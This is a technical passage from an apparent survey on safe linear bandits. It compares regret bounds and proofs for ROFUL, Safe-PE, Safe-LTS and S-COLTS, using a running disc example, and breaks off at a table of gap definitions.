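$$\gamma_t \ \ge\ \frac{\tau}{\tau + 2\tilde w_t}, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \gamma_t \ \ge\ 1 - \frac{2w_t}{\tau} .$$

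Here the learner actually carries out the shrinking, on an action it has computed.

The elliptical potential lemma controls the widths of actions the learner plays, so the proof still has to replace $\tilde w_t$ by $w_t$. Hutchinson and colleagues use the norm bound for this. Actions have length at most 1, so $\gamma_t$ is never below $\tau/S_\mu$, where $S_\mu$ is the assumed bound on the length of the cost vector, and $\tilde w_t$ is at most $w_t S_\mu/\tau$. With $S_\theta$ as the corresponding bound for the reward vector, their theorem says that with high probability

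$$\text{Regret}(T) \ \le\ \frac{S_\theta + S_\mu}{\tau}\cdot 2\beta_T\sqrt{2dT\log\left(1+\frac{T}{\lambda d}\right)} .$$

They write $b$ for the threshold, so this is their factor of $1/b$. The order is $d\sqrt{T}/\tau$ up to logarithms, the same as for LC-LUCB with a safe action that has zero reward. The available actions and the threshold may also change from round to round.

For the disc, the leading factor in the regret bound is 5, compared with 3.5 for LC-LUCB. Over 10,000 rounds, this gives a bound of about 8,900, compared with 6,230 for LC-LUCB. The difference comes from the crude step in the proof. Once $w_t$ is small compared with $\tau$, the fraction $\gamma_t$ is close to 1 and $\tilde w_t$ is hardly larger than $w_t$. By the elliptical potential lemma, the number of rounds with larger widths grows only like a power of $\log T$. For long runs, the factor is therefore $1 + \|\theta^*\|/\tau$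 plus lower-order terms, and $1 + \|\theta^*\|/\tau$ is also 3.5 for the disc.

### When this helps

The factor $1 + \|\theta^*\|/\tau$ contains the true length of the reward vector, whereas a fixed bonus must be set from an upper bound on the best reward. If the learner in the disc knew only that this reward was at most 2, the fixed bonus would have to be 11 times the ordinary one instead of 6 times, and the factor in its regret bound would rise from 3.5 to 6. ROFUL doesn't use the upper bound, except through its small effect on $\beta_t$.

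Comparing the theorems as printed, Hutchinson and colleagues find that ROFUL has the smaller bound when

$$S_\theta - \|\theta^*\| \ >\ S_\mu - \tau .$$

The left side is large if the learner has greatly overestimated the possible reward. The right side is small if the threshold is loose, since a threshold of $S_\mu$ or more rules out no actions.

A loose limit also helps in a way the bounds don't show. If the threshold in the disc example is raised to 0.9, the best action overall, $(1, 0)$, becomes safe because its cost is 0.8. Once the widths near $(1, 0)$ are well below 0.05, $\tilde x_t$ passes the pessimistic test at full length, and ROFUL behaves exactly like unconstrained UCB. LC-LUCB would keep a bonus of 3.2 times the ordinary size for the whole run. In simulations, ROFUL also did better on average with larger thresholds.

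### A gap between directions

In an ordinary linear bandit, a gap in reward between the best action and every other action lowers regret. Such a gap is of little use here because a star-convex set contains slightly shortened versions of $x^*$, which earn almost as much. When the actions form a polygon, ordinary UCB plays only the corners, but the safety constraint creates new corners whose positions the learner doesn't know.

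Hutchinson and colleagues therefore compare $x^*$ only with actions in other directions. Their reward gap, here called $g$, is

$$g = \inf\big\{\langle x^* - x, \theta^*\rangle \ :\ x \text{ is safe and not a positive multiple of } x^*\big\} .$$

In the disc, $g$ is zero because directions very close to that of $x^*$ offer almost the same reward. It is also zero for every convex action set that contains a safe action off the line through the origin and $x^*$, because the segment from $x^*$ to that action is available and safe, and it contains points off the ray that are arbitrarily close to $x^*$.

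The gap $g$ is positive only if the best safe action on one ray beats the best safe action on every other ray by some fixed margin. The simplest case is a trial that gives each patient one of $K$ drugs at an adjustable dose. The actions form $K$ segments that meet at dose zero, and $g$ is positive if one drug at its highest safe dose beats all the others at theirs. The gap can also be positive when there are infinitely many directions. For example, the action set could be a disc of radius 0.5 together with the segment from the origin to $x^* = (0.870, -0.493)$. With the reward vector, cost vector and threshold of the running example, the best safe action off the segment is $(0.5, 0)$, so the gap is 0.370.

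With a positive gap, ROFUL rarely picks a wrong direction. To see why, extend or shorten the chosen action to the true safe end of its ray and call the result $v_t$. If the direction is right, $v_t$ equals $x^*$. If it is wrong, $v_t$ earns at least $g$ less than $x^*$. But the argument behind the regret bound also shows that $v_t$ earns at most $4Sw_t/\tau$ less, where $S$ is the larger of $S_\theta$ and $S_\mu$. A wrong choice is therefore possible only when

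$$w_t \ \ge\ \frac{\tau g}{4S} .$$

The elliptical potential lemma limits how often widths can be that large, and the number of rounds with a wrong direction is at most

$$\bar B = \frac{32\,S^2\,\beta_T^2\,d}{\tau^2 g^2}\,\log\left(1+\frac{T}{\lambda d}\right) .$$

Since $\beta_T^2$ is of order $d\log T$, this is of order $d^2\log^2 T/(\tau^2g^2)$. For the disc with the added segment and the constants used so far, $\bar B$ is about 99,000 for a run of a million rounds and about 171,000 for a run of a billion. ROFUL doesn't need to know $g$ to achieve this bound. Hutchinson and colleagues also prove a bound of the same order for the method with a fixed enlarged bonus.

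### Dropping the other dimensions

A learner that knows $g$, or a positive lower bound on it, can compute $\bar B$ and use it to recognise the best direction. PD-ROFUL (PD stands for "problem-dependent") does this by running ROFUL until it has played one direction more than $\bar B$ times. That direction must be the best one, because the wrong directions together are played at most $\bar B$ times. For the same reason, this phase lasts at most $2\bar B + 1$ rounds.

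The learner then discards its estimates and restarts ROFUL on that one ray, choosing only the length. This is a problem with $d = 1$, whose regret doesn't depend on the original dimension. Up to logarithms, the two phases together have regret of order

$$\frac{d^2}{\tau^2 g} + \frac{\sqrt T}{\tau} .$$

For fixed $g$ and a long enough run, the second term dominates, so the leading term no longer has a factor of $d$. This helps little in low dimensions. For the disc with the added segment and a million rounds, the bound for PD-ROFUL is about 123,000, slightly above the 116,000 for plain ROFUL.

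Regret of order $\sqrt T$ remains even after the learner has found the best direction. *Doubly-Optimistic Play for Safe Linear Bandits* (Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama, 2022) shows why with a one-dimensional example. The learner picks a number $x$ between 0 and 1, earns $x$, and must keep $ax$ at or below $1/4$ for an unknown $a$. Suppose $a$ is either $(1+\epsilon)/2$ or $(1-\epsilon)/2$. The best safe choices in the two cases differ by about $\epsilon$, and the learner needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ noisy measurements to tell the cases apart. Until then, a safe learner has to assume the larger $a$, and it loses about $\epsilon$ per round if the smaller one is true. With $\epsilon = 1/\sqrt T$, this lasts for essentially the whole run, and the loss adds up to order $\sqrt T$. Since the example has only one direction, the loss comes entirely from not knowing exactly where the limit is.

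### Finitely many directions

PD-ROFUL requires a gap and knowledge of its size. Hutchinson and colleagues also give an algorithm that requires neither, provided that the action set consists of a finite number $k$ of segments from the origin, as in the example of the $K$ drugs. They call this a finite star-convex set, although each segment contains infinitely many actions.

Finiteness helps because it allows a smaller error bar. The factor $\sqrt d$ inside $\beta_t$ pays for an ellipsoid that covers the estimation error in every direction at once. If the learner only cares about one fixed direction $u$, and has chosen its actions without looking at the noise, the error of $\langle u, \hat\theta\rangle$ is a weighted sum of independent noise terms. A standard bound for such sums doesn't involve the dimension. The learner can apply it to each of the $k$ directions and add up the failure probabilities,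 which costs only a logarithm of $k$:

$$\beta = R\sqrt{2\log\frac{4kJ}{\delta}} + \sqrt\lambda\,S .$$

Here $J$ is the number of times the learner recomputes its estimates, about $\log_2 T$. The bound covers every length along a ray because doubling an action doubles both its error and its width. With 100 drugs in 100 dimensions, a million rounds and $\delta = 0.02$, the first term is $5.1R$, compared with $43R$ for the corresponding term in the ordinary $\beta_T$.

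UCB picks each action based on all earlier rewards, so it violates the condition that the actions must not depend on the noise. The algorithm, Safe-PE ("Safe Phased Elimination"), therefore works in phases, each twice as long as the one before. It keeps a list of directions that might still be the best, with a known safe length for each. At the start, this is the length that the norm bound allows.

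Within a phase, the learner always plays the listed direction with the widest error bar, at its certified length. The widths depend only on which actions it has played, so noise in the current phase doesn't affect these choices. At the end of the phase, the learner estimates both vectors from that phase's data alone, removes directions whose reward is too low, and lengthens the remaining actions as far as it can certify with the new estimates.

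The removal rule has to be more lenient than in ordinary elimination algorithms, because the best direction may appear to give low reward when the learner can't yet certify much of its length as safe. Safe-PE therefore allows for the largest reward each direction could still gain from lengthening, which is of order $S/\tau$ times its confidence width. As long as the error bars hold, it never removes the best direction.

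Because the learner always plays the widest error bar, no listed direction can end a phase with a width above the average of the widths played in it. The elliptical potential lemma bounds that average, and the regret comes out as order

$$\frac{\sqrt{dT}}{\tau^2},$$

with $k$ only in the logarithm. This doesn't contradict the $d\sqrt T$ lower bound for linear bandits in general. If the directions are the $2^d$ corners of a hypercube, $\log k$ is proportional to $d$, and the rate returns to $d\sqrt T$.

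The saving comes with a worse dependence on $\tau$. A direction may start with a certified length of only $\tau/S$ and later reach length 1, so error bars from one phase can be too small by a factor of $S/\tau$ for the lengths used in the next. The proof accounts for this with a second factor of $1/\tau$. The bound also has large constants. For $\tau = 0.4$ and $S = 1$, the theorem multiplies $\beta\sqrt{2dT\log(1+T/(\lambda d))}$ by 800, whereas the ROFUL theorem multiplies its own version of this expression, with the larger $\beta_T$, by 10. The theorem settles how regret scales with the dimension, but it gives no reason to prefer Safe-PE in a problem of moderate size. Safe-PE also assumes independent noise and a fixed action set, neither of which ROFUL requires.

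### Measurements that must lie in a convex set

Some limits apply to several measured quantities together. For instance, a robot arm that measures a horizontal and a vertical force might have to keep the total force below a maximum. Hutchinson and colleagues call such limits "linked convex constraints". After playing an action $x$, the learner measures $n$ numbers with mean $Ax$, where the matrix $A$ is unknown. $Ax$ must lie in a known convex set $\mathcal G$ that contains a ball of radius $r$ around the origin.

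For each action, the data now give a box of plausible values for $Ax$, centred on the estimate and extending by the confidence width $w$ on each side. The optimistic set contains the actions whose box touches $\mathcal G$, and the pessimistic set contains those whose box lies entirely inside $\mathcal G$. The rest of ROFUL stays the same.

The proof needs a new way to bound how far the learner must shorten $\tilde x_t$. Pick a point $u$ that lies both in the box of $\tilde x_t$ and in $\mathcal G$. Shortening the action by a factor $\alpha$ shrinks the box too, and all of it then lies within $2\alpha w$ of $\alpha u$ in each coordinate, or within $2\sqrt n\,\alpha w$ in ordinary distance. Since $\mathcal G$ is convex and contains both $u$ and the ball of radius $r$, it also contains a ball of radius $(1-\alpha)r$ around $\alpha u$. The shortened box fits inside that ball if

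$$\alpha = \frac{r}{r + 2\sqrt n\,w} .$$

This is the earlier formula with $r/\sqrt n$ in place of $\tau$. The same replacement in the ROFUL theorem gives regret of order $\sqrt n\,d\sqrt T/r$. The factor $\sqrt n$ comes from fitting a box into a ball. If $\mathcal G$ only sets a separate upper limit for each measurement, the learner can check the limits one at a time, and the factor disappears.

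### The same step in other problems

Gangrade and Saligrama reuse the scaling step in S-COLTS but replace the search over the optimistic set with random noise. Hutchinson, Chen and Alizadeh (2025), in *Optimistic Safety for Online Convex Optimization with Unknown Linear Constraints*, apply the scaling step when the convex loss function changes every round. They run a standard online algorithm on the optimistic set and scale its choices back into the pessimistic set. For fixed constraints, this lowers the best known regret without violations from order $T^{2/3}$ to order $\sqrt T$.

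Hutchinson, Jiang and Alizadeh (2026), in *Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control*, apply this approach to controlling a system with unknown linear dynamics. Their learner computes an optimistic control policy, described by the covariance it should produce in the system, then mixes in the covariance that results from applying no control until it can verify that the mixture is safe. The regret is again of order $\sqrt T$, compared with $T^{2/3}$ in earlier work on systems with several dimensions. But the constraints differ. The earlier algorithms kept the system within its limits for every possible bounded disturbance, while the new one allows unbounded disturbances and meets each limit with a set probability at each step.

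## How can Thompson sampling be kept safe?

LC-LUCB and ROFUL both look for the action with the highest optimistic reward, a computation that can be hard even when the set of actions is convex. Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, replaces the bonus with random noise. In each round the learner adds noise to its estimated reward vector and plays the action that would be best if the result were the true vector:

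$$\tilde\theta_t = \hat\theta_t + \beta_t V_t^{-1/2}\eta_t, \qquad x_t = \arg\max_x \langle x, \tilde\theta_t\rangle .$$

Here $\eta_t$ is a fresh random vector. The matrix $V_t^{-1/2}$ makes the noise large in directions that the learner has rarely tried. For an action $x$, the noise changes the estimated reward by $\langle u, \eta_t\rangle$ confidence widths, where $u$ is the unit vector along $V_t^{-1/2}x$.

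Thompson's version was Bayesian, with $\tilde\theta_t$ drawn from the learner's posterior distribution. Abeille and Lazaric (2016), in *Linear Thompson Sampling Revisited*, showed that any noise will do if it meets two conditions:

- **Anti-concentration.** For every vector $u$ of length 1, $\langle u, \eta_t\rangle$ is at least 1 with probability at least some constant $p > 0$.
- **Concentration.** The length of $\eta_t$ is at most of order $\sqrt{d\log(d/\delta)}$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.

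The uniform distribution on the sphere of radius $\sqrt{3d}$ meets both conditions. The length is then always $\sqrt{3d}$, and $p$ is at least 0.28 in every dimension and 0.37 in the plane.

The first condition makes the learner optimistic often enough. In the worst case, the estimated reward of $x^*$ is too low by one confidence width. With probability at least $p$, the noise adds at least that much back. The perturbed reward of $x^*$ is then at least its true reward, and the perturbed reward of the chosen action is at least as high as that of $x^*$. Thompson sampling is optimistic in this sense in at least a fraction $p$ of rounds on average, while UCB is optimistic in every round.

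### Why occasional optimism is enough

The loss in one round splits into two parts:

$$\langle x^* - x_t, \theta^*\rangle = \big(\langle x^*, \theta^*\rangle - \langle x_t, \tilde\theta_t\rangle\big) + \langle x_t, \tilde\theta_t - \theta^*\rangle .$$

Let $\gamma_t$ be $\beta_t$ times the largest likely length of $\eta_t$. The second part is at most $(\beta_t + \gamma_t)\|x_t\|_{V_t^{-1}}$, so the elliptical potential lemma bounds its sum over rounds. The first part is positive only if the draw was not optimistic.

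To bound it, imagine a second draw $\tilde\theta'$ in the same round that did turn out optimistic, with best action $x'$. Since $x_t$ is the best action for $\tilde\theta_t$, it has at least as high a perturbed reward as $x'$, and therefore

$$\langle x^*, \theta^*\rangle - \langle x_t, \tilde\theta_t\rangle \ \le\ \langle x', \tilde\theta'\rangle - \langle x', \tilde\theta_t\rangle \ \le\ 2\gamma_t\|x'\|_{V_t^{-1}} .$$

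The learner never makes this second draw, but $x'$ has the same distribution as the actions it plays after optimistic draws. Optimistic draws make up at least a fraction $p$ of all draws, so the expected width of $x'$ is at most $1/p$ times the expected width of $x_t$. The first part is therefore at most $2\gamma_t/p$ times the expected width of $x_t$, and the elliptical potential lemma applies again.

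Abeille and Lazaric derive the same inequality from convex geometry. Their regret bound is of order $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$ up to logarithmic factors, which is $\sqrt d$ times the bound for UCB.

### Safe-LTS

Safe Linear Thompson Sampling (Safe-LTS), by Moradipari and colleagues (journal version 2021), was the first Thompson sampling algorithm with a regret guarantee for this kind of safety constraint. Safe-LTS adds noise only to the reward estimate. The learner estimates the cost vector as usual, forms the pessimistic set, and plays the action in that set with the highest reward under the noisy estimate. The known safe action is the origin, so the safety margin is the threshold $\tau$.

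Safety doesn't depend on the sampling noise, because every action in the pessimistic set is safe as long as the cost ellipsoid contains the true cost parameter. The same-round comparison still works because the pessimistic set depends only on past data, so the actions for both draws come from the same set. But optimism is harder to achieve, since the optimal action $x^*$ is usually outside the pessimistic set.

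The remedy starts from the shortened action $\alpha x^*$ that the analyses of Safe-LUCB and LC-LUCB also use. Let $w^*$ be the confidence width of $x^*$. The pessimistic set contains $\alpha x^*$ for $\alpha = 1/(1 + 2w^*/\tau)$, so the chosen action has a perturbed reward of at least $\alpha\langle x^*, \tilde\theta_t\rangle$. The draw is optimistic if this is at least $\langle x^*, \theta^*\rangle$, or equivalently if

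$$\langle x^*, \tilde\theta_t\rangle \ \ge\ \langle x^*, \theta^*\rangle + \frac{2w^*}{\tau}\,\langle x^*, \theta^*\rangle .$$

The noise contributes $w^*\langle u, \eta_t\rangle$ to the left side. It has to make up for an estimation error of at most $w^*$ and for the last term on the right. If actions have length at most $L$ and the reward vector has length at most $S$, no reward exceeds $LS$, and the last term is at most $2w^*LS/\tau$. Every term now contains $w^*$, which cancels. The draw is optimistic whenever

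$$\langle u, \eta_t\rangle \ \ge\ 1 + \frac{2LS}{\tau} .$$

So the noise has to reach $1 + 2LS/\tau$ with constant probability, whereas in ordinary Thompson sampling it only has to reach 1. Moradipari and colleagues write $C$ for the threshold $\tau$. It is enough to multiply any noise that works for the ordinary problem by this factor.

With $L = S = 1$, the factor is $1 + 2/\tau$, which equals the multiplier $\alpha_r$ that LC-LUCB applies to its bonus when the known safe action is the origin and has zero reward. In the disc, both are 6. The factors match because both algorithms must make up for the reward lost by shortening $x^*$. LC-LUCB does this with a fixed bonus, and Thompson sampling does it with noise.

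Moradipari and colleagues also tried this factor in a UCB method. The method did badly on one test problem over 10,000 rounds, and they concluded that it does not achieve $\sqrt T$ regret in general. The later proof for LC-LUCB shows that the method does achieve it, at least when the learner uses the usual ellipsoids.

### Safe-LTS in the disc

In the earlier example, the learner has played $(0.4, 0)$ a thousand times. If the noise is uniform on a circle of radius $6\sqrt6 \approx 14.7$, Safe-LTS has a total probability of about 92 per cent of next playing $(-0.744, 0.668)$ or $(-0.744, -0.668)$, the two actions that LC-LUCB ranked highest. Without the factor of 6 the probability would still be 66 per cent, whereas UCB with its ordinary bonus never left the axis. This fits what Moradipari and colleagues observed, that random noise by itself helps the learner enlarge the pessimistic set, although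 their proof requires the larger noise.

They suggest normally distributed noise with independent entries of variance $1 + 2LS/\tau$. That meets the condition for any fixed threshold, but the probability $p$ shrinks quickly as the threshold gets smaller. In the disc, noise with variance 6 reaches 6 in a given direction only 0.7 per cent of the time. Setting the *standard deviation* to 6 raises this to 16 per cent. It gives a better guarantee, because the regret bound contains $1/p$:

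$$\text{Regret}(T) \le \Big(\beta_T + \gamma_T\big(1 + \tfrac4p\big)\Big)\sqrt{2dT\log\Big(1+\frac{TL^2}{\lambda}\Big)} + \frac{4\gamma_T}{p}\sqrt{\frac{8TL^2}{\lambda}\log\frac4\delta}\,,$$

$$\gamma_T = \beta_T\left(1+\frac{2LS}{\tau}\right)\sqrt{c\,d\log(c'd/\delta)} .$$

The constants $c$ and $c'$ depend on the noise distribution, and $\beta_T$ uses the failure probability $\delta/(6T)$. Since $\beta_T$ and the last square root in $\gamma_T$ are each of order $\sqrt d$ up to logarithmic factors, the bound is of order $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$ for a fixed threshold, the same rate as Thompson sampling without a safety constraint.

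The bound has large constants. For the disc with the circular noise and a million rounds, it is about 4.4 million, five times the loss from always playing the origin. It falls below that loss only after about 32 million rounds, whereas the LC-LUCB bound falls below it within 10,000. Much of the difference comes from the factor $4/p$, which is about 11 here.

Moradipari and colleagues expected the need for extra noise to fade as the pessimistic set approaches the true safe set. They tried reducing the noise linearly to zero over the run, which lowered regret in their simulations, but they have no proof that this works. The derivation above doesn't support the idea when $x^*$ lies on the limit, because $w^*$ cancels and the condition is the same in every round. If $x^*$ has slack, it eventually enters the pessimistic set, and from then on noise that reaches 1 is enough.

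### Adding noise to the constraints as well

ROFUL avoids LC-LUCB's larger bonus by first choosing an action that might be unsafe and then shortening it. Gangrade and Saligrama's algorithm, S-COLTS ("Scaling Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling"), applies the same approach to Thompson sampling. After a warm-up with the known safe action $x_0$, each round has three steps.

1. The learner adds noise to its estimates of the reward vector and of every cost vector.
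2. It finds a preliminary action $y_t$, which has the highest perturbed reward among the actions whose perturbed costs are all within their limits.
3. It plays the mixture $x_t = \rho_t y_t + (1-\rho_t)x_0$, where $\rho_t$ is the largest share of $y_t$ that keeps the mixture in the pessimistic set.

The second step adds only linear constraints to those of the action set, so it takes less computation than optimising over the curved pessimistic set. The preliminary action may be unsafe, but the third step corrects this. The safety guarantee also holds here whatever noise the learner uses.

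The hard part is choosing the noise. If the reward and each of the $m$ constraints get separate random vectors, $x^*$ meets all the perturbed limits only when $m$ independent draws are all favourable. Suppose that $x^*$ lies on every limit and that every estimate is wrong by a full width in the unfavourable direction. In high dimensions, each draw corrects its own estimate with a probability of about 0.28. With ten constraints and the reward, all eleven draws do so less than once in a million rounds.

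A learner can still do well when $x^*$ fails a perturbed limit, because another good action may satisfy it. Gangrade and Saligrama tested this on a safe region shaped like a regular polygon with $m$ sides, with the best action at one corner. With independent noise, the rate at which $x^*$ stayed both feasible and attractive fell exponentially with $m$, but the rate at which the perturbed problem as a whole had an optimistic value stayed stable up to $m = 1{,}000$. Independent noise may therefore work, but nobody has proved that its regret grows more slowly than $T$.

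### One random vector for the reward and all costs

S-COLTS avoids the problem by drawing a single vector $\zeta_t$, which it adds to the reward estimate and subtracts from every cost estimate:

$$\tilde\theta_t = \hat\theta_t + \beta_t V_t^{-1/2}\zeta_t, \qquad \tilde\mu^{(i)}_t = \hat\mu^{(i)}_t - \beta_t V_t^{-1/2}\zeta_t \quad \text{for every } i .$$

Gangrade and Saligrama call this coupled noise. To see why it works, let $w^*$ again be the confidence width of $x^*$, and let $u$ point along $V_t^{-1/2}x^*$. As long as the ellipsoids hold,

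$$\langle x^*, \tilde\theta_t\rangle \ge \langle x^*, \theta^*\rangle + w^*\big(\langle u, \zeta_t\rangle - 1\big), \qquad \langle x^*, \tilde\mu^{(i)}_t\rangle \le \tau_i - w^*\big(\langle u, \zeta_t\rangle - 1\big) .$$

If $\langle u, \zeta_t\rangle$ is at least 1, the perturbed reward of $x^*$ is at least its true reward, and $x^*$ also meets every perturbed limit. This event has probability at least $p$ regardless of the number of constraints, which affects only $\beta_t$, as in LC-LUCB.

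The required noise level is 1, as in the ordinary problem, whereas Safe-LTS needs $1 + 2LS/\tau$ because its optimisation usually excludes $x^*$. Here the noise on the costs brings $x^*$ back into the optimisation, so any noise distribution that works without constraints also works with them.

The disc illustrates the effect of single draws, using the estimates from the ROFUL example, $\hat\theta_t = (0.98, 0.05)$ and $\hat\mu_t = (0.75, 0.62)$, and a confidence width of 0.1 for every action of length 1. In this example, $\zeta_t$ has length $\sqrt6$ and points either along $x^*$ or in the opposite direction.

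| | $\zeta_t$ along $x^*$ | $\zeta_t$ opposite to $x^*$ |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbed reward of $x^*$ (true value 0.87) | 1.07 | 0.58 |
| Perturbed cost of $x^*$ (limit 0.4) | 0.10 | 0.59 |
| Preliminary action $y_t$ | (0.985, −0.174) | (0.755, −0.656) |
| True cost of $y_t$ | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| Share $\rho_t$ | 0.55 | 1 |
| Reward lost in the round | 0.33 | 0.11 |

The first draw makes $x^*$ appear to have a high reward and a low constraint value, but it also leads to a preliminary action well over the limit, which the learner has to shorten by almost half. The second draw excludes $x^*$, yet the learner loses less. An optimistic draw is therefore not always better for the current round, and the proof needs a condition that both kinds of draw can meet.

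Agrawal and Goyal had introduced a suitable one in their 2013 analysis of Thompson sampling. Let $\ell(x) = \langle x^* - x, \theta^*\rangle$ be the reward that an action $x$ loses, and let $W_t(x)$ be its confidence width, enlarged to cover the noise as well. For noise on the sphere, $W_t(x) = (1+\sqrt{3d})\,\beta_t\|x\|_{V_t^{-1}}$. An action is *unsaturated* if $\ell(x) \le W_t(x)$, which means that it either loses little reward or has a large confidence width. In the table, the enlarged width of each preliminary action is 0.34, so both are unsaturated.

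Coupled noise makes the preliminary action unsaturated with constant probability. A saturated action $x$ has a perturbed reward of at most $\langle x, \theta^*\rangle + W_t(x)$, which is less than the true reward of $x^*$. Whenever $\langle u, \zeta_t\rangle \ge 1$, the action $x^*$ is available in the perturbed problem and its perturbed reward is at least its true reward, so the learner cannot choose a saturated action.

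### The look-back argument

The proof for S-COLTS must still bound the loss in rounds where the preliminary action is saturated. The proof for Safe-LTS compared two draws from the same round, which worked because both draws had the same available actions. In S-COLTS, each draw also changes the perturbed limits, so the best action for one draw may break the limits of another, and the two draws are no longer directly comparable.

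Gangrade and Saligrama instead compare round $t$ with the last earlier round $s$ in which the preliminary action $y_s$ was unsaturated. The action $y_s$ may also break the perturbed limits of round $t$, but not by much. It met the perturbed limits of round $s$, and the perturbed cost vectors of both rounds are close to the true ones. Its perturbed cost in round $t$ is therefore at most the threshold plus

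$$W = W_s(y_s) + W_t(y_s) .$$

To fit $y_s$ into the limits of round $t$, the proof mixes it with $x_0$. The learner makes sure beforehand that $W_t(x_0)$ is at most a third of the margin $\Gamma$, so the perturbed cost of $x_0$ is below the limit by at least $2\Gamma/3$. It follows that the mixture

$$z = \sigma y_s + (1-\sigma)x_0, \qquad \sigma = \frac{\Gamma}{\Gamma + 3W},$$

meets every perturbed limit in round $t$. Since $y_t$ was the best action within those limits, its perturbed reward is at least that of $z$. Converting perturbed rewards back to true ones gives

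$$\ell(y_t) \ \le\ \sigma\,\ell(y_s) + (1-\sigma)\,D + W_t(y_t) + W_t(z),$$

where $D$ is the reward shortfall of $x_0$. Because $y_s$ is unsaturated, $\ell(y_s)$ is at most $W_s(y_s)$. The share $1-\sigma$ is at most $3W/\Gamma$, so the second term is at most $3W D/\Gamma$. Everything on the right is now a width or $D/\Gamma$ times a width.

The learner moves $y_t$ towards $x_0$ to get the action it plays, $x_t$, and this move adds another loss of the same form. Gangrade and Saligrama show that the widths of the preliminary actions are at most a constant times those of the actions played, after allowing for the shares $\rho_t$ and $\sigma$. The loss in round $t$ is then at most a constant times $(1 + D/\Gamma)$, multiplied by the enlarged widths of $x_t$ and $x_s$.

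Summing over all rounds counts the width of $x_s$ once for each round whose bound uses it. These are the rounds after $s$, up to and including the next unsaturated one. Each round has at least a constant probability of being unsaturated, so the average number of these rounds is bounded by a constant. Simply bounding the longest gap between unsaturated rounds would add a factor of $\log T$, which a martingale argument removes. The total is then at most a constant times the sum of all the widths, plus a small term that doesn't grow with $T$. The elliptical potential lemma bounds the sum of the widths, which completes the proof.

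The argument also works for Thompson sampling without constraints. Abeille and Lazaric had already used the idea of looking back to explain their proof informally, but Gangrade and Saligrama know of no earlier analysis that carries it out in full.

### The regret of S-COLTS

With noise on the sphere of radius $\sqrt{3d}$, S-COLTS keeps every action safe and has, with high probability,

$$\text{Regret}(T) = \left(1+\frac D\Gamma\right)\tilde O\big(\sqrt{d^3T}\big) + \frac D\Gamma\,\tilde O\!\left(\frac{d^2}{\Gamma}\right),$$

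where $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms. With several constraints, $\Gamma$ is the smallest margin. In the disc, $1 + D/\Gamma$ is about 3.2.

Safe-LTS has a similar factor, $1 + 2LS/\tau$, but computes it from upper bounds and builds it into the noise. S-COLTS's bound uses the true shortfall $D$ without needing $D$ as an input, just as ROFUL's bound adapts to the true length of the reward vector. If $x_0$ earns 0.05 less than $x^*$ and has a margin of 0.1, the factor for S-COLTS is 1.5.

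The second term in the bound comes from the warm-up and from later returns to $x_0$. It hardly grows with $T$, but it can dominate for a long time. With measurement noise of scale 1, two dimensions and a margin of 0.1, the learner may have to play $x_0$ hundreds of thousands of times. A learner that already knows the mean reward and costs of $x_0$ can avoid this by taking $x_0$ as the origin, as in ROFUL, because the width of the origin is always zero.

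The action set only has to be star-convex around $x_0$, because the algorithm and the proof mix actions only with $x_0$. However, finding $y_t$ may be harder if the set isn't convex.

Action sets that change from round to round are harder to handle. Coupled noise still works, because its proof uses only the best safe action of the current round. Gangrade and Saligrama say informally that their regret bound carries over if one action is always safe by a known margin. But the look-back proof compares $y_t$ with an action from an earlier round, which may no longer be available. They also give a second proof that compares two draws from the same round. It looks easier to extend, but its bound has a much larger additive term, of order $d^5/\Gamma^4$. They consider it unrealistic to assume that one action is always safe, since an action that is safe for one user may be unsafe for another. A learner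 might know a safe action for each user but not its margin, and then it couldn't tell how far it may move from that action.

Two variants, E-COLTS and R-COLTS, use the same noise without a known safe action and allow a limited amount of violation.

### Where the extra factor of √d comes from

The regret bounds of both algorithms contain $d^{3/2}$, while those of LC-LUCB and ROFUL contain $d$. The additional $\sqrt d$ comes from requiring the noise to reach 1 in whichever direction turns out to matter, not from the safety constraint.

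By anti-concentration, each of the $d$ coordinates of the noise vector $\eta_t$ is at least 1 with probability $p$ and at most −1 with probability $p$. Each coordinate therefore has mean square at least $2p$, so the mean squared length of $\eta_t$ is at least $2pd$. Its typical length is of order $\sqrt d$, even though it only needs to reach 1 along $x^*$. The learner picks its action after the draw and tends to favour actions that point along the noise, so the proof must allow for an error of order $\sqrt d$ confidence widths in the action played, compared with one width for UCB.

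Thompson sampling can fail badly with smaller noise. Hamidi and Bayati (2020), in *On Worst-case Regret of Linear Thompson Sampling*, studied the Bayesian form of the algorithm, which leaves out the factor $\beta_t$, so its noise vector is about as long as the estimation error. Suppose the learner can choose between doing nothing, which earns zero, and an action $A$ that points along its estimation error. The learner underestimates $A$ by the full length of the error. Only about $1/\sqrt d$ of the noise's length lies along $A$, which is rarely enough to correct the estimate. When it isn't enough, the learner does nothing, learns nothing and faces the same choice in the next round. The same would happen if it could also play any point between the two, because a linear objective is always highest at one end of a segment.

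This example requires an adversary who knows the learner's error and offers $A$ because of it. Hamidi and Bayati also construct examples without such an adversary, including one with a fixed action set. If the real noise or the real distribution of reward vectors has a different variance from the one the algorithm assumes, the regret can grow in proportion to $T$ for a number of rounds exponential in $d$. This can happen even if the measurements are *less* noisy than assumed. They also show that a slightly modified algorithm can add much less noise, of constant size up to logarithmic factors, if the best action varies enough between rounds.

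*When and why randomised exploration works (in linear bandits)* (2025) proves regret of order $d\sqrt T\log T$ without enlarged noise when the action set is smooth and strongly convex, meaning that its boundary has no corners or flat parts. The disc in the running example meets this condition, but its safe part doesn't, because the limit cuts the disc along a straight line. The best safe action lies at the corner where that line meets the circle. The theorem therefore doesn't remove the extra $\sqrt d$ for safe Thompson sampling.

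Gangrade and Saligrama nevertheless recommend smaller noise in practice. In a test problem with nine dimensions and nine constraints, they reduced the noise radius from the theoretical 5.2 to 0.5, and the chosen actions were still unsaturated in nearly every round. With smaller noise, the regret guarantee no longer holds, but the safety guarantee does.

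## How much regret must safety cost?

Every upper bound on regret so far for a learner that must always be safe gets worse as the safety margin shrinks, but this may be due to the particular algorithm or its proof. A lower bound shows how much of the regret comes from the safety requirement itself, because it holds for every algorithm that meets the requirement.

### Three quantities that papers call a gap

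Papers use the word "gap" for several different quantities, which makes their bounds easy to misread.

| Quantity | Definition | Name in the papers | Value in the disc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety margin $\Gamma$ | $\tau$ minus the cost of the known safe action $x_0$ | "safety gap" in Pacchiano and colleagues | 0.4 |
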